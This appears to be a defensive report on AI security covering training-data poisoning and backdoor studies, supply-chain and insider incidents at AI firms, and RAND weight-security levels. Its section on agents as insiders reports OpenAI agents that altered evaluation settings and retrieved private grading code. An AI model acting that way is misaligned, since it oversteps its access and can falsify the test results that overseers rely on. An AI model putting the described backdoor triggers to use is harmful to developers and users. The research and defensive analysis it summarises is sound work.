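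Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. This would make larger models harder to poison, because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and planted a backdoor intended to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

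| Poisoned documents | Share of training text, smallest model | Share of training text, largest model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0014% | 0.00006% | No reliable backdoor |
| 250 | 0.0035% | 0.00016% | Backdoor in all four sizes |
| 500 | 0.0070% | 0.00032% | Backdoor in all four sizes |

The shares apply to models trained on the standard 20 tokens per weight. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but 250 poisoned documents were enough for both.

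This result is limited to a backdoor that makes models produce gibberish, which is a nuisance. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it straight after the main training. They did not put these models through the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, so they did not show that the backdoor would survive it. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that make a model write unsafe code or bypass safeguards.

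Souly and colleagues also tested a more harmful behaviour in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer dangerous requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. However, an attacker would have to add poisoned examples to the fine-tuning data, which is usually less exposed than the public web.

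### Later experiments

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a backdoor that could do serious damage by making an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. They trained small models on poisoned text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that type commands into a computer. One trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. The other was a company's name in a file path, which could appear in the victim's own request.

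| Model size | Success with the file path | Success with the planted string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

In these figures, an attack counts as successful if any of the agent's 32 attempts at a request includes the malicious command, so the success rate for a single attempt is lower. The backdoor hardly ever activated without its trigger, and the poisoned models scored within a point of clean ones on general tests.

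The poison made up 0.1 per cent of the training text, or about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500 documents, the largest agent ran the command on 1.4 per cent of requests containing the planted string, in a single training run. The gibberish experiment does not show that 250 documents are enough to take over an agent. Hu and colleagues did not test the more effective file-path trigger with so few documents, so the number an attacker would need is still unknown.

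An attacker must also get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment on a public web page would get that far:

3.4% of pages have comments × 71.9% of comments survive text extraction × 5.5% of those pages pass the quality filters ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents would have to try about 190,000 pages, of which roughly 6,000 would have comment sections. Software could automate this. However, Graf and colleagues inserted their comments into saved copies of pages, so moderators could not delete them.

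The evidence on whether larger models are more vulnerable is mixed. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over its rival, and found that clean fine-tuning removed more of it from larger models. The smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect and the largest kept under 15 per cent. Hu and colleagues found the opposite for their commands. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) also found a larger model more vulnerable, since poisoned fine-tuning data changed attitudes to more public figures in a model with 27 billion weights than in smaller ones. A vague preference may be easier to train away than a fixed response to a trigger.

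Developers can't count on later training to remove a backdoor either. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on pairs of better and worse answers deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning, but the same kind of training left Hu and colleagues' backdoor almost unchanged. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend limiting what an agent can do and checking risky commands before they run. These measures work even if no one has found the poison.

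### The "AI Data Security" guidance

The NSA and its partners published *AI Data Security* in May 2025, before any of these experiments. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends it to defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. *AI Data Security* covers three risks.

| Risk | What could happen to a claims model | Main controls |
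|---|---|---|
| Data supply chain | The developer buys sample claims that already contain false billing codes | Use reliable sources, check files on arrival, ask suppliers to certify their data |
| Maliciously modified data | Someone alters clerks' corrections before the developer trains on them | Restrict access, look for anomalies, filter the data before every training run |
| Data drift | Doctors start using treatment codes that the model has never seen | Monitor inputs and outputs, retrain on current data |

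Many large training datasets are lists of web links, so anyone who buys an expired web address on the list can change what later developers download. The agencies say an effective attack can cost as little as $60. Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages at known times, so an attacker could make a false edit just before a page is copied, leaving editors no time to correct it. The agencies cite an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia this way. They suggest copying pages in random order or freezing edits until someone has reviewed them.

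Text collected from the open web is harder to protect because there is no trusted original to compare it with. The agencies suggest accepting information only if it appears on many sites. That would stop someone who controls a few pages, but perhaps not someone who posts the same claim in thousands of comment sections.

Another piece of the guide's advice looks weaker than it did in 2025. When there are few poisoned examples, the agencies suggest adding clean data until it "outnumbers" them, but 20 times as much clean text did not help in the gibberish experiment. However, Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor slowly weakened when they trained a model on clean data alone after the poisoning, so the timing of the clean data may matter more than the amount.

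The agencies also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that gradual changes in performance are probably drift, while sudden ones are more likely to be an attack. This could help the ministry notice crude tampering, but it would not reveal a backdoor, which leaves everyday performance unchanged until someone uses the trigger.

### What a valid signature proves

A cryptographic hash is a short code that software calculates from a file's contents. The widely used SHA-256 method produces a 256-bit hash for a file of any size, and changing a single character in the file produces a completely different hash. A dataset's publisher posts its hash so that developers can check their downloaded copies. The developer calculates the hash of the copy, and if it differs from the posted one, the file has changed.

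A hash is little use if the attacker can replace the posted code as well as the file. A digital signature solves this problem. The publisher signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key:

verify(public key, hash of the received file, signature) → valid or invalid

An attacker who alters the file cannot make a valid signature for it without the secret key. A provenance record shows where the data came from, who changed it and when. The agencies recommend that each person who revises a dataset sign the new version, and that developers keep the record in a database that permits additions but not edits. A developer who discovers poisoned data can then trace its source and find the models trained on it.

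A valid signature does not show that the file was free of tampering when the publisher signed it. Suppose a contractor adds 250 false claims to a dataset of 100,000 and then signs it. Every later signature check will succeed, because the developer has received exactly what the contractor signed. A hash check will also succeed on a web page that already contained a poisoned comment when the curator calculated the hash. Developers still need to inspect the contents and decide which suppliers they trust.

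### Unsafe model files and packages

A model file can carry malicious code or a backdoor in the model's numerical weights. Some older formats, including Python's pickle, can contain code that runs as soon as someone loads the file. Newer formats such as safetensors hold only the weights and a description of how to arrange them, which makes loading a stranger's model much safer, but the weights can still contain a backdoor. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) describes how attackers can use compromised model files to pass backdoors on to everyone who builds on them.

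Developers also install thousands of ready-made software packages, many of which install others automatically. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* reports that on 11 May 2026 the hacking group TeamPCP released 84 malicious files across 42 packages from TanStack, an open-source project for building web applications. The wider campaign hit more than 170 packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* lists the French developer Mistral's Python package among them.

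The Next Web's *OpenAI says no user data was touched in the TanStack npm worm* reports that the attackers took over TanStack's release system while it was building the packages. They did not steal a password to publish the files. A provenance record would therefore have correctly listed TanStack's release system as the source, even though the software was malicious.

OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the attack reached two employees' devices. The attackers gained unauthorised access to some of the internal code repositories that the two employees could use, and took "limited credential material" from those repositories. OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had reached customer data or production systems, stolen its intellectual property or altered its software.

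The repositories also held certificates that OpenAI uses to sign its apps. An attacker with a stolen certificate might be able to make a fake ChatGPT app look genuine. OpenAI found no sign of this, but it replaced the certificates and told Mac users to update their apps by 12 June. Outside investigators were helping, but OpenAI published its account just two days after the malicious packages appeared, so its statement that there was "no evidence" of wider access does not prove that none occurred.

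OpenAI had already begun to introduce a setting that blocks newly released packages until they reach a minimum age, which gives other people time to discover malicious code. OpenAI says the new configuration would have prevented the download, but the two devices did not have it yet. The setting may also delay urgent security fixes unless a company makes exceptions.

### Analytics vendors and labelling contractors

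An attacker who breaches a supplier can expose a developer's customers without entering the developer's own systems. OpenAI used the analytics company Mixpanel to study how people used the website for its programming interface. In November 2025, an attacker got into Mixpanel after sending a fraudulent text message and took a dataset that included names and email addresses (Jungco, 2025, *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach*). OpenAI said in its original statement, reproduced in OODA Loop's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident*, that no chats, requests to its models, passwords, access keys or payment details were exposed.

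The stolen names and addresses could still help someone write a convincing fake message from OpenAI. Mixpanel discovered the intrusion on 9 November but did not give OpenAI the affected dataset until 25 November, according to Techzine's *OpenAI sees API data breach via Mixpanel hack*. OpenAI told the public the next day and stopped using Mixpanel.

The first statement also said that ChatGPT users were not affected. In December, OpenAI corrected this in *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), saying that a limited number of ChatGPT users who had submitted help requests or logged in to the developer website were affected. It said it had notified these users at the same time as everyone else affected.

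Labelling contractors hold more sensitive material because they write or grade the examples developers use for fine-tuning. Mercor, which supplies training data to major AI companies, confirmed a breach that may have exposed company and user data (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). In its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), Mercor told the experts who work for it that the incident had affected their personal information.

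Mercor installed a malicious version of LiteLLM, an open-source tool. TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages* traces that version to a maintainer's compromised account, and probably to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used. A flaw in a scanner could thus affect an AI developer through LiteLLM and Mercor, even if the developer had never bought anything from the scanner's makers.

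These reports are about stolen data, not altered training examples. Still, an intruder who could change a contractor's files might be able to poison a model with far fewer examples than an attacker would need on the public web. Souly and colleagues note that researchers have done much less work on how practical this route is.

### A bill of materials for AI

A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a program. If a package turns out to be malicious, an organisation can search its lists to find which of its systems contain the package. An ordinary list does not cover training data or model weights, so the G7's cyber agencies have been working on an addition for AI.

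*A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) set out the idea of a software bill of materials for AI. On 12 May 2026, the day after the TanStack attack, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published 50 recommended entries for one, in seven groups.

| Group | Entries | What the ministry could learn about its assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who wrote the list and when, with a signature |
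| System | 9 | Its components, where data flows, and how the system uses that data |
| Models | 13 | Who made the model, the hash of its weights, and which earlier models it came from |
| Datasets | 10 | Where the training data came from and whether it included medical records |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The supporting software and hardware |
| Security | 4 | Protections, certifications and known flaws |
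| Performance | 2 | Security test results and reliability |

Agencies from all seven G7 countries published the document with the European Commission, but it creates no legal requirement or technical standard and does not specify how to implement the list. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from France's cyber agency, says changes are expected as AI develops. The working group considered but left out an entry for how much an AI system can do on its own, partly because countries may deal with autonomy through safety rules. That entry would have helped the ministry judge how much harm a compromised agent could do.

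The general list, which the AI entries are meant to supplement, has wider support. In July 2026, CISA and 17 other agencies, including several from outside the G7, updated it in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026).

The working group accepts that a list alone will not secure a supply chain, and wants organisations to connect it to tools that scan for known flaws. The list's accuracy also depends on its author. Even if "web crawling" is a truthful entry for a dataset's origin, the ministry could not tell from it whether any of the pages contained poisoned data. A list of the assistant's components also might not include the software on the developer's laptops, which is where the malicious package reached OpenAI.

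The ministry could still require its supplier to provide a bill of materials and update it with every new version of the assistant. The ministry's engineers could then check for a compromised package themselves instead of waiting for the supplier to tell them.

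## What can insiders take, and how are they caught?

Passwords, firewalls and encryption keep out people who have no right to use a system, but insiders already have that right. When a researcher opens a file of training code, the log entry looks the same whether they want to fix a bug or take the code to a rival. Insiders also know which files are valuable and often know what the security team checks. An outside attacker might need months to learn this.

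Limits on outgoing data protect documents as poorly as they protect patient records, because text takes up little space. Ten thousand pages of plain text, at 3 kilobytes a page, come to only 30 megabytes.

Insiders misuse their access for different reasons, so no single precaution works against all of them.

| Insider | What might happen at an AI developer | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | An engineer copies chip designs to start a rival company | Narrow access, log checks, the threat of prosecution |
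| Coerced | A foreign state threatens an employee's relatives unless the employee hands over code | A safe way to report the threat |
| Careless | A researcher explains an unpublished training method at a party | Clear rules about what is secret, and fewer people who know it |
| Departing | An employee takes project files to use in the next job | Log checks around the resignation, quick removal of access |

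The groups overlap, since a departing employee may be stealing files or may think of them as their own work. A measure that helps with one kind of insider can backfire with another. The threat of prosecution may deter a malicious employee, but it could lead a coerced one to hide the coercion.

### The Google engineer who copied chip secrets

Linwei Ding joined Google in May 2019 and worked on software that made graphics processors more efficient for machine learning. He took thousands of pages of trade secrets, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Tech Newsday's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China-linked startups* (2026) says they covered graphics processors, Google's own AI chips and its networking hardware. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese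 Firm* (2026) reports that he wanted them for a startup in China.

The indictment, unsealed in March 2024, alleged that Ding copied files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. Google noticed a later upload in December 2023, but Ding told its investigator that the files were only a record of his work. At the end of that month, Google learned that he had presented himself at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of a startup. It then searched his past network activity and found the earlier copying, which had begun about 19 months before.

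In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage (stealing them to benefit a foreign government). In August the judge upheld the trade-secret convictions but acquitted him of economic espionage. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found too little evidence that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government.

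*Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing and that the US State Department has sanctioned his business network. If the indictment's dates are right, a theft that a judge called feeble went unnoticed for 19 months at Google, despite the company's very large security budget. A more careful insider might have gone unnoticed for longer.

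### xAI's claim against a former researcher

In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first 20 or so engineers, who had helped develop and train its model Grok. Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) summarises the complaint, which alleges that Li copied trade secrets to his own devices on 25 July. He also completed a sale of about $7 million in xAI shares that day. He resigned three days later, having accepted a job at OpenAI.

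xAI says it discovered the copying on 11 August, during a routine review of security logs. That was 17 days after the alleged theft, much faster than in Ding's case, but still long enough for someone to make further copies. xAI also says that Li confessed in a handwritten note and gave it access to his devices. However, he had allegedly changed the password of an account that held some of the files, and xAI found other accounts that he had not disclosed.

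These are allegations in a civil complaint, not a court's findings. The complaint did not name OpenAI as a defendant or allege that Li ever worked there.

### A recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in a room where executives discussed unpublished research and strategy. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) names the suspect as Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer since July 2025. He could enter the company's offices but was not authorized to use that room. Prosecutors allege that he installed the recorder about two days before staff found it.

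The room had no security camera at the time, but cameras elsewhere had recorded Alfozan near it almost a dozen times in September, according to *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026). OpenAI used its own models to study the device and work out where it had come from. It also put a camera in the room, which the FBI says filmed Alfozan checking behind the television. Staff later found a similar recorder in a bag he had left unattended, and the FBI arrested him on 9 October. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

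Finding a device within two days would be very quick, but the recording may have started much earlier. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that investigators later found dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations, some with AI transcripts sorted by date and content. If so, OpenAI found one device quickly after missing many earlier recordings.

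Alfozan is charged with intercepting conversations, not with theft or espionage, and has not been convicted. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) cites a defence motion saying prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work for Saudi Arabia. On 24 November the judge granted his release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," the judge said, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reports that prosecutors asked the court the next day to detain him again because of his contacts with Saudi officials, and that a hearing was due on 3 December. Prosecutors also said many of the recordings might contain trade secrets.

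*OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports researchers' view that AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. File permissions could have made the bugging harder to plan, but they would not have stopped a microphone, as a locked room might have. Information Age's *OpenAI worker arrested after recording device found in office* (2026) reports prosecutors' allegation that Alfozan asked AI chatbots about meeting rooms and executives' calendars. An internal assistant that answers such questions for every employee can help a spy choose a room, although the questions may also leave evidence for investigators.

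### Protecting knowledge that fits in a conversation

An insider can leak a training method by explaining it to someone, which isn't possible with a model's weights. A ten-minute conversation at 150 words a minute conveys about 1,500 words. Because the conversation doesn't cross a company network, upload limits and checks on the model's responses can't stop it, and the developer may have no record of the leak.

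Small ideas can also be very valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of the transformer's attention mechanism, a central part of today's language models, which is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call. They found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend.

A July 2026 study lists 44 attack vectors against algorithmic insights, compared with 38 in RAND's earlier study of weights. Many do not involve hacking. Experts consulted for the 2026 study rated spying through people, and exploiting weaknesses in a developer's staff and procedures, as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. Careless employees are a major part of the problem because they may accidentally reveal a method in a conference talk or casual conversation.

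The number of people who know a secret therefore matters a great deal. If each person independently has a probability *p* of leaking it in a year, and *n* people know it:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With an illustrative 1 per cent chance per person, the combined chance is about 10 per cent for ten people, 39 per cent for 50 and over 99 per cent for 500.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalisation their central principle, which means dividing information among groups so that few people know all of it. If a training process takes tens of thousands of lines of code, one team could know how the developer cleans its data and another how it designs the network. No single member could reveal the whole process. But an idea that fits into two sentences is hard to divide, so the developer can only limit who hears it.

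The study sets out five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which match RAND's five classes of attacker. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Main measures | Effect on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 and ISL2 | OC1 and OC2 | Basic security, established good practice and access based on need | Little disruption |
| ISL3 | OC3 | Formal classification, compartments, an insider-threat programme, separated networks and supplier checks | More substantial, but probably workable in an ordinary company |
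| ISL4 and ISL5 | OC4 and OC5 | Isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication | Major changes to daily work, perhaps with government help and years of preparation |

A developer has to add these measures to its protection for the weights, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them. It can still protect its weights and its insights to different levels. For example, if it thinks the weights are the more likely target, it might defend them against states but defend its insights only against OC2 attackers.

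The study's ratings are less informative than those in RAND's study of weights. Twenty experts each answered yes or no on whether an attack was feasible, and RAND converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. A high score therefore means that most experts thought an attack could work, not that it would usually succeed.

### AI agents as insiders

An AI agent with credentials can misuse its access much as an employee can. On 19 July 2026, five OpenAI agents ran commands on the company's own research computers. They built on other agents' work, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026).

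Grading code scores a model's answers in a test. An agent that has the code may be able to raise its score without getting better at the task, which would make the result misleading. Developers use test results to decide whether a model is safe to release, so the damage could go beyond the loss of secret code.

The four kinds of human insider have rough equivalents among AI agents. An agent may pursue a goal its developer did not intend, or an outsider may steer it through prompt injection. An agent may read a routine instruction too broadly and open files nobody meant it to use. An agent from a finished project may still hold a working credential, like a former employee whose account nobody closed.

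However, agents can do damage much faster than people. A clerk at the health ministry might open 50 claims in a day, while an agent that read one claim a second would get through 3,600 in an hour. Copies of the same model also share the same weaknesses, so a hostile document that misleads one agent could mislead hundreds. One employee's dishonesty is much weaker evidence that other employees are dishonest.

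Developers cannot check an AI agent's references or deter it with the threat of prison, but they can test its behaviour before giving it access. They must test it again when they change the model, its instructions or its tools. Agents are easier to monitor than employees, because recording an agent's every command doesn't intrude on its privacy as it would a person's. Each agent should have its own credential, because if it uses an employee's, it is difficult to tell from the logs which of them opened a file.

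### What the precautions cost

Vetting can reveal debts, conflicts of interest or false statements before a developer gives someone access. It is less useful against a person whose plans change later. Ding had worked at Google for three years before the alleged copying began, so a background check when he was hired might have found nothing. Repeated checks are more likely to detect such a change, but they intrude further into employees' finances and relationships.

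Using nationality to judge who might steal secrets would be unfair to many people and would miss many thieves. Suppose 1,500 of a developer's 5,000 employees are foreign nationals, and four of them and four citizens would steal secrets. Foreign nationals in this example are more than twice as likely to steal as citizens, but keeping them all away from sensitive work would still exclude 1,496 honest employees and leave half the thieves in place.

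States can sometimes pressure their citizens abroad, especially those with family at home, so a developer has reason to ask about particular ties. It can ask everyone the same questions, including whether they have an undeclared job or company. In the Google case, the decisive clue was a startup, but the court found too little evidence of collusion with a foreign government.

Compartments can slow research, because researchers often improve a method by combining it with someone else's. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that training methods often require broad access within research teams. At the pace of recent years, a developer's methods become about three times as efficient in a year. If compartments slowed its progress by a tenth, they would become about 2.7 times as efficient. That delay may be worthwhile to protect an insight that would stay secret for years, but not one that rivals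 are likely to discover within weeks.

Monitoring has the best record in these cases, since log reviews uncovered the alleged copying at xAI and showed how much Ding had taken. Reviewers can focus on large downloads and transfers to personal accounts. Reading every message or recording every meeting might catch more careless talk, but employees would lose much of their privacy. It would also create an archive of confidential conversations, the same material the recorder at OpenAI was allegedly meant to collect, and the staff who managed the archive would be powerful insiders themselves.

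Monitoring especially endangers whistleblowers. An employee who copies documents to show a regulator that a model is dangerous may leave the same log entries as a thief. If employees expect the security team to identify anyone who contacts a regulator, some will stay silent about serious problems. A developer can reduce this risk by providing a reporting channel that the security team cannot monitor, and by having someone outside the management chain review investigations of people who have raised safety concerns. Technical limits, such as requiring two people to approve an export of weights, also reduce the need to watch individuals.

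Removing access promptly costs less, but on its own it often comes too late. xAI alleges that Li copied its files three days before he resigned, so closing his account on the day he resigned would not have prevented the copying. If xAI had checked his recent downloads that day, it might have found the copying after three days instead of 17. A developer that cuts off everyone who resigns loses their help in handing over work, and employees may respond by hiding their plans to leave. The developer could instead remove departing employees' access to weights and unpublished methods but let them keep working on ordinary projects. It also needs to check the access of any agents they set up, because an agent with its own credential can keep working after its owner has left.

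## Which access controls work, and against whom?

Suppose an engineer at the company that developed the ministry's model wants to run an experiment on its weights. The developer's systems must check who is asking, what that person may do and for how long, and whether a colleague agrees. An attacker who has stolen the engineer's password faces the same checks, but a dishonest engineer already passes many of them, so a developer needs different controls for insiders and outsiders.

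### Logging in

Attackers can collect passwords with a fake login page, so many companies also require a code from a text message or phone app. This is enough for SL1, the lowest of RAND's five security levels. But a fake page can also collect the code and pass it to the real site within seconds. In 2024, RAND cited a report of a criminal service that could defeat such logins for $400 a month.

From SL2 upwards, RAND recommends that anyone who works with the weights log in with a hardware security key. The key signs a one-time challenge that includes the website's address, so the real site rejects a signature made for a fake one. This stops ordinary phishing, however convincing the message, but not an attacker who has taken over a user's computer and waits for them to log in. To reduce that risk, RAND recommends requiring the key again for every sensitive action or after about a minute, though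 malicious software could still act within that minute.

Attackers can also target the process for replacing lost keys, for example by phoning the help desk and pretending to be an engineer. At SL5, RAND allows no way to recover a key that protects the weights, so if staff lose the key, they also lose the data it protects.

### Small permissions that expire

Least privilege limits what an attacker can do with one stolen account. At SL1, a developer needs only a few standard roles, such as engineering or human resources. At SL3, RAND suggests allowing at most 100 people to run their own code on the weights with restricted output, at most 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 to copy them.

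The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to a model's weights. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others considered such a limit unnecessary or unworkable. A limit of any size still leaves the weights exposed to the people who keep their access. Permissions also fail through simple mistakes. RAND cites a 2023 report that AI researchers at Microsoft had accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data.

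Credentials that expire quickly are less useful to a thief, and they stop working even if someone forgets to close a former employee's account. Gekker and colleagues recommend giving each AI agent a temporary identity with permissions for one task, instead of all the access its user has. Expiry alone is weak protection against an agent, because it could read hundreds of claims before a 15-minute credential runs out. An attacker who controls the machine that requests credentials can also keep requesting new ones.

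If the database verifies credentials by itself, the check is fast, but the ministry may be unable to cancel a credential before it expires. A central check allows immediate cancellation but adds a delay. Gekker and colleagues expect the delay to matter less for AI agents, because their tasks usually take longer than routine exchanges between programs.

### Asking a second person

From SL3, RAND requires at least two people to approve any change to sensitive code. Copying the full weights requires approval from several people, including a senior executive. These rules stop an insider acting alone or an outsider who has taken over one account.

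Two-person approval fails if the two people work together, if an attacker controls both accounts, or if the second person approves requests without reading them. At SL4, RAND adds a delay of at least 24 hours for changes to the software that gives access to the weights. Without the delay, an attacker who controls several employees' computers could propose and approve a change overnight.

Two-person approval becomes much weaker when AI agents replace the people. If each reviewer misses one malicious change in ten, two reviewers who make independent mistakes would both miss about one in 100, but two copies of the same model could both miss the same one in ten. Gekker and colleagues therefore advise against relying on agents to review each other. But agents may also send human reviewers so many requests that they stop reading carefully.

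### Using the weights without reading them

Once the engineer has approval, the experiment can run without the engineer getting a copy of the weights. RAND describes three ways to do this at SL3.

One access control is to give engineers a small set of functions that the security team has reviewed, such as one that accepts text and returns the model's answer. Even a function that looks harmless can leak the model if it returns any single weight on request, because an engineer can call it repeatedly until they have the whole model.

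Another option is to let the engineer run any code but limit the amount of output. RAND suggests capping total output at 1 per cent of the size of the weights per year, which is 10 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. But it also suggests allowing up to 50 accounts one gigabyte each per month, or 600 gigabytes a year in total. An attacker who controlled all 50 accounts could copy the uncompressed model in 20 months, or in less than three months if it could be compressed sevenfold. A developer should therefore set one limit for all accounts together.

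The remaining option is an isolated room where the engineer can work freely but cannot bring in or take out any electronic device. This suits research that needs full access to the weights, which many popular tools for debugging a model or studying its inner workings require. The main drawback is that engineers have to travel to the room and can't easily share results.

### Cutting the network connection

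An isolated network has no internet connection, so an attacker needs an insider, a supplier or a physical device to get in. This is a major obstacle for criminals, but states are used to dealing with it. According to press reports that RAND cites, a recruited insider helped with the Stuxnet attack, in which malicious software sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme.

An isolated network must also receive code and training data from outside, and either could carry an attack. In their draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a physically separate area until software has screened it, with people reviewing anything suspicious. They acknowledge that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

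The draft sets its strictest rules for the "weight enclaves", the parts of the network that hold the weights. Only tested and signed code may run there, and engineers may not write code interactively. Traffic between sites must pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a fault in one does not expose it. The draft also bans cameras and microphones throughout the secure areas, which might have made the bugging of a meeting room at OpenAI harder.

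Isolation can also weaken over time as staff add connections and exceptions. To detect this, RAND suggests having a test program inside the protected area constantly try to contact the internet. If it succeeds, the network is no longer isolated.

### Keeping a record that nobody can erase

Logs help investigators only if an intruder cannot alter them. RAND calls for a log that accepts new entries but not edits from SL2 upward. At SL4, one-way hardware sends the log to a separate network, so even an intruder with full control of the main network cannot erase entries that have already arrived.

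These measures preserve evidence but do not stop a theft. Google's records helped it establish what Linwei Ding had taken, but Google examined them long after the copying began. Some developers may also plant a fake copy of the weights that nobody has a reason to open, so any access raises an alarm. RAND includes such traps at SL3 but notes that many experts consider them ineffective.

### What RAND requires at each level

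RAND combines these controls into five levels, each of which includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Main protections for the weights | Wider requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1 | Basic encryption, access log, login with a password and code | Least privilege with a few roles, yearly internal review |
| SL2 | Most OC2 | Storage only on servers, hardware security keys, logs that nobody can edit | Outside testing, security staff on call at all hours |
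| SL3 | OC3, including insiders | Central storage, narrow interfaces, two-person approval | Insider-threat programme, continuous testing, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most OC4 operations | Physically separate storage, output limits built into hardware, confidential computing | About 100 security staff, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Plausibly most OC5 operations | Completely isolated network or sealed hardware module, nobody works alone | Extremely trusted suppliers, eight independent layers |

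A developer can reach SL2 largely by applying ordinary security measures well everywhere. But SL2 doesn't cover insider threats, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks at that level. SL3 does, mainly by limiting how many people can access the weights and what those people can do.

The jump to SL4 is larger because RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at critical points. A state may know of dozens of unpublished flaws, and if a program enforces the output limit, the state might use one of them to switch the limit off. It cannot do this if the limit is the physical capacity of a cable. RAND doubts that an ordinary cloud service could meet SL4, so the ministry should be sceptical if its supplier claims SL4 for a copy of the model on a standard cloud server.

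States' stock of unpublished flaws also explains why RAND doubles the number of independent layers at SL4 and again at SL5. If an attacker had a 50 per cent chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all of them would be:

0.5² = 25% for two layers, 0.5⁴ ≈ 6% for four, 0.5⁸ ≈ 0.4% for eight

This works only if the layers are independent. If there were also a 1 per cent chance of a flaw that defeated all eight at once, such as a fault in a shared login system, the attacker's overall chance would rise from 0.4 to about 1.4 per cent. Removing shared weaknesses may therefore help more than adding a ninth layer.

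These measures are expensive and slow down research. At SL4, for example, the security team can veto product decisions.

The evidence is weaker for the higher levels. RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but their opinions on the highest levels ranged from the view that SL3 would stop every attacker to the view that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The levels are best understood as RAND's summary of expert judgement in 2024, and some details may already be out of date. For example, SL3 allows up to seven days to install critical security updates on the systems that serve customers, which is a long time now that AI helps attackers exploit known flaws.

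### Hardware that does not exist yet

RAND wrote in 2024 that no developer could reach SL5 yet. Hardware is part of the problem. A model that serves customers cannot run on a completely isolated network, so RAND proposed sealing its weights in a device that can run the model but cannot output the weights. Banks and certificate authorities already use simpler devices of this kind to protect encryption keys.

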